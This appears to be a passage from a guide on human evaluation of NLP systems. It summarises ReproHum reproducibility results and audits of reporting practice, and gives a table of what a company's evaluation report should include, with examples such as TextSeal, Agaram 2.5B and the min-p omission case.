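ReproHum, a project on the reproducibility of human evaluation, set out to repeat published studies in natural language processing (NLP). *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project found 177 papers and kept 116 that were suitable and affordable. Fewer than 5% of these were repeatable from public information alone. The researchers wrote to the authors about all 116 but received replies for only 39%. They ended up with enough information for 15 papers (13%). When authors couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had moved to another job and nobody had kept the files.

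The project chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them while preparing. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) later reported flaws in all six, including loading the wrong system's outputs, excluding participants ad hoc, and publishing numbers that didn't match the data. Readers couldn't have detected most of these flaws from the papers. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but the project hadn't chosen them for being bad.

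The 2025 round covered six other experiments. In three, every repeat gave the same ranking of systems as the original. In the other three, at least one repeat gave a different ranking. One of these three asked raters to score from 0 to 100 how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate the original conditions closely when they repeated it in *ReproHum #0669-08*, but the system with the highest original score, 90, came last with 46.

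Across 26 measures that laboratories have repeated since 2023, results tended to be more stable with more raters and fewer possible answers. Belz and colleagues calculated how much each system's scores varied between the original and the repeats, relative to their average. This variation was about 16% for comparisons and 23% for direct ratings. Raters counted faults in the two least stable measures, although another counting task was fairly stable. The studies differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most, but the pattern somewhat supports the company's choice of simple comparisons and yes/no flags.

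### What to report

Papers still report their human evaluations poorly. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 recent papers on long-form text generation against 20 items, such as payment and the number of raters. The median paper reported seven, and no paper reported all 20. About half gave the raters' guidelines or justified the qualities they measured, 9% reported statistical metrics such as significance tests, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. The audit counted an item as reported if the paper mentioned it at all, however briefly.

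*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. For 90% of tasks, the paper reported how annotators were recruited, but for only 19% it reported whether they were trained. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. In 2022, NLP conferences introduced a checklist, which authors can fill in without anyone checking the answers. Reporting was already improving before then, and the checklist didn't produce a clear jump.

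Even careful authors can report their results inconsistently. In a sample paragraph describing their own study, Mei and colleagues report 73% agreement on yes/no questions and a kappa of 0.54, but in their methods section they report 81% and 0.51.

The company's report should cover at least the following.

| What to report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The decision, the targets, the rule for combining them and the date the company fixed them | Whether anyone moved a target after seeing results |
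| The source, number and mix of prompts | Which requests the result applies to |
| Both systems' versions and settings, and the number of outputs generated per prompt | Whether the team selected outputs or tuned only one system |
| The exact questions, anchors and flag definitions, with a screenshot | What the raters were judging |
| The number of raters, and their recruitment, expertise, training and pay | Whether they could do the task |
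| The number of judgements per output and per rater | Whether a few people dominate the result |
| The exclusion rule, and results with and without exclusions | Whether removing raters changed the verdict |
| Counts of wins, ties and losses, ratings at each point and outputs with each flag | Whether another rule for ties or averages changes the result |
| An interval for each result, and agreement between raters | How precise and consistent the judgements are |
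| The reason for the sample size | Which differences the study would probably have missed |
| All planned tests, early looks, breakdowns and changes to the plan | How many chances there were to find something |
| Individual judgements, where privacy allows | Whether the calculations are right |

Most of this fits on a page, with the questions and data in an appendix. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) provides a more detailed datasheet and a tool for filling it in. A team that completes the datasheet before collecting judgements may notice decisions it hasn't made yet.

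*TextSeal* is a good current example of reporting by developers. It gives the number of samples in each language, the number of raters per sample (three), separate counts for each kind of tie, the agreement between raters, and the equivalence margin. Readers can use these figures to recalculate the main comparison, and can treat ties differently if they disagree with the paper's approach.

*Agaram 2.5B* has much less human evidence. In its only human rating of replies, the first author compared two early versions of the model blind on 30 prompts. The report says that nobody rated the released model's replies at scale, so readers know that its quality scores come from a model judge.

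In a 2024 paper, the developers of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word, reported that people had compared it with one existing method, top-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that people had also scored a second existing method, and that the 2024 paper had omitted these scores, a third of the total, without explanation. After critics raised the problem, the developers added the missing scores to a table but didn't revise their conclusions to match.
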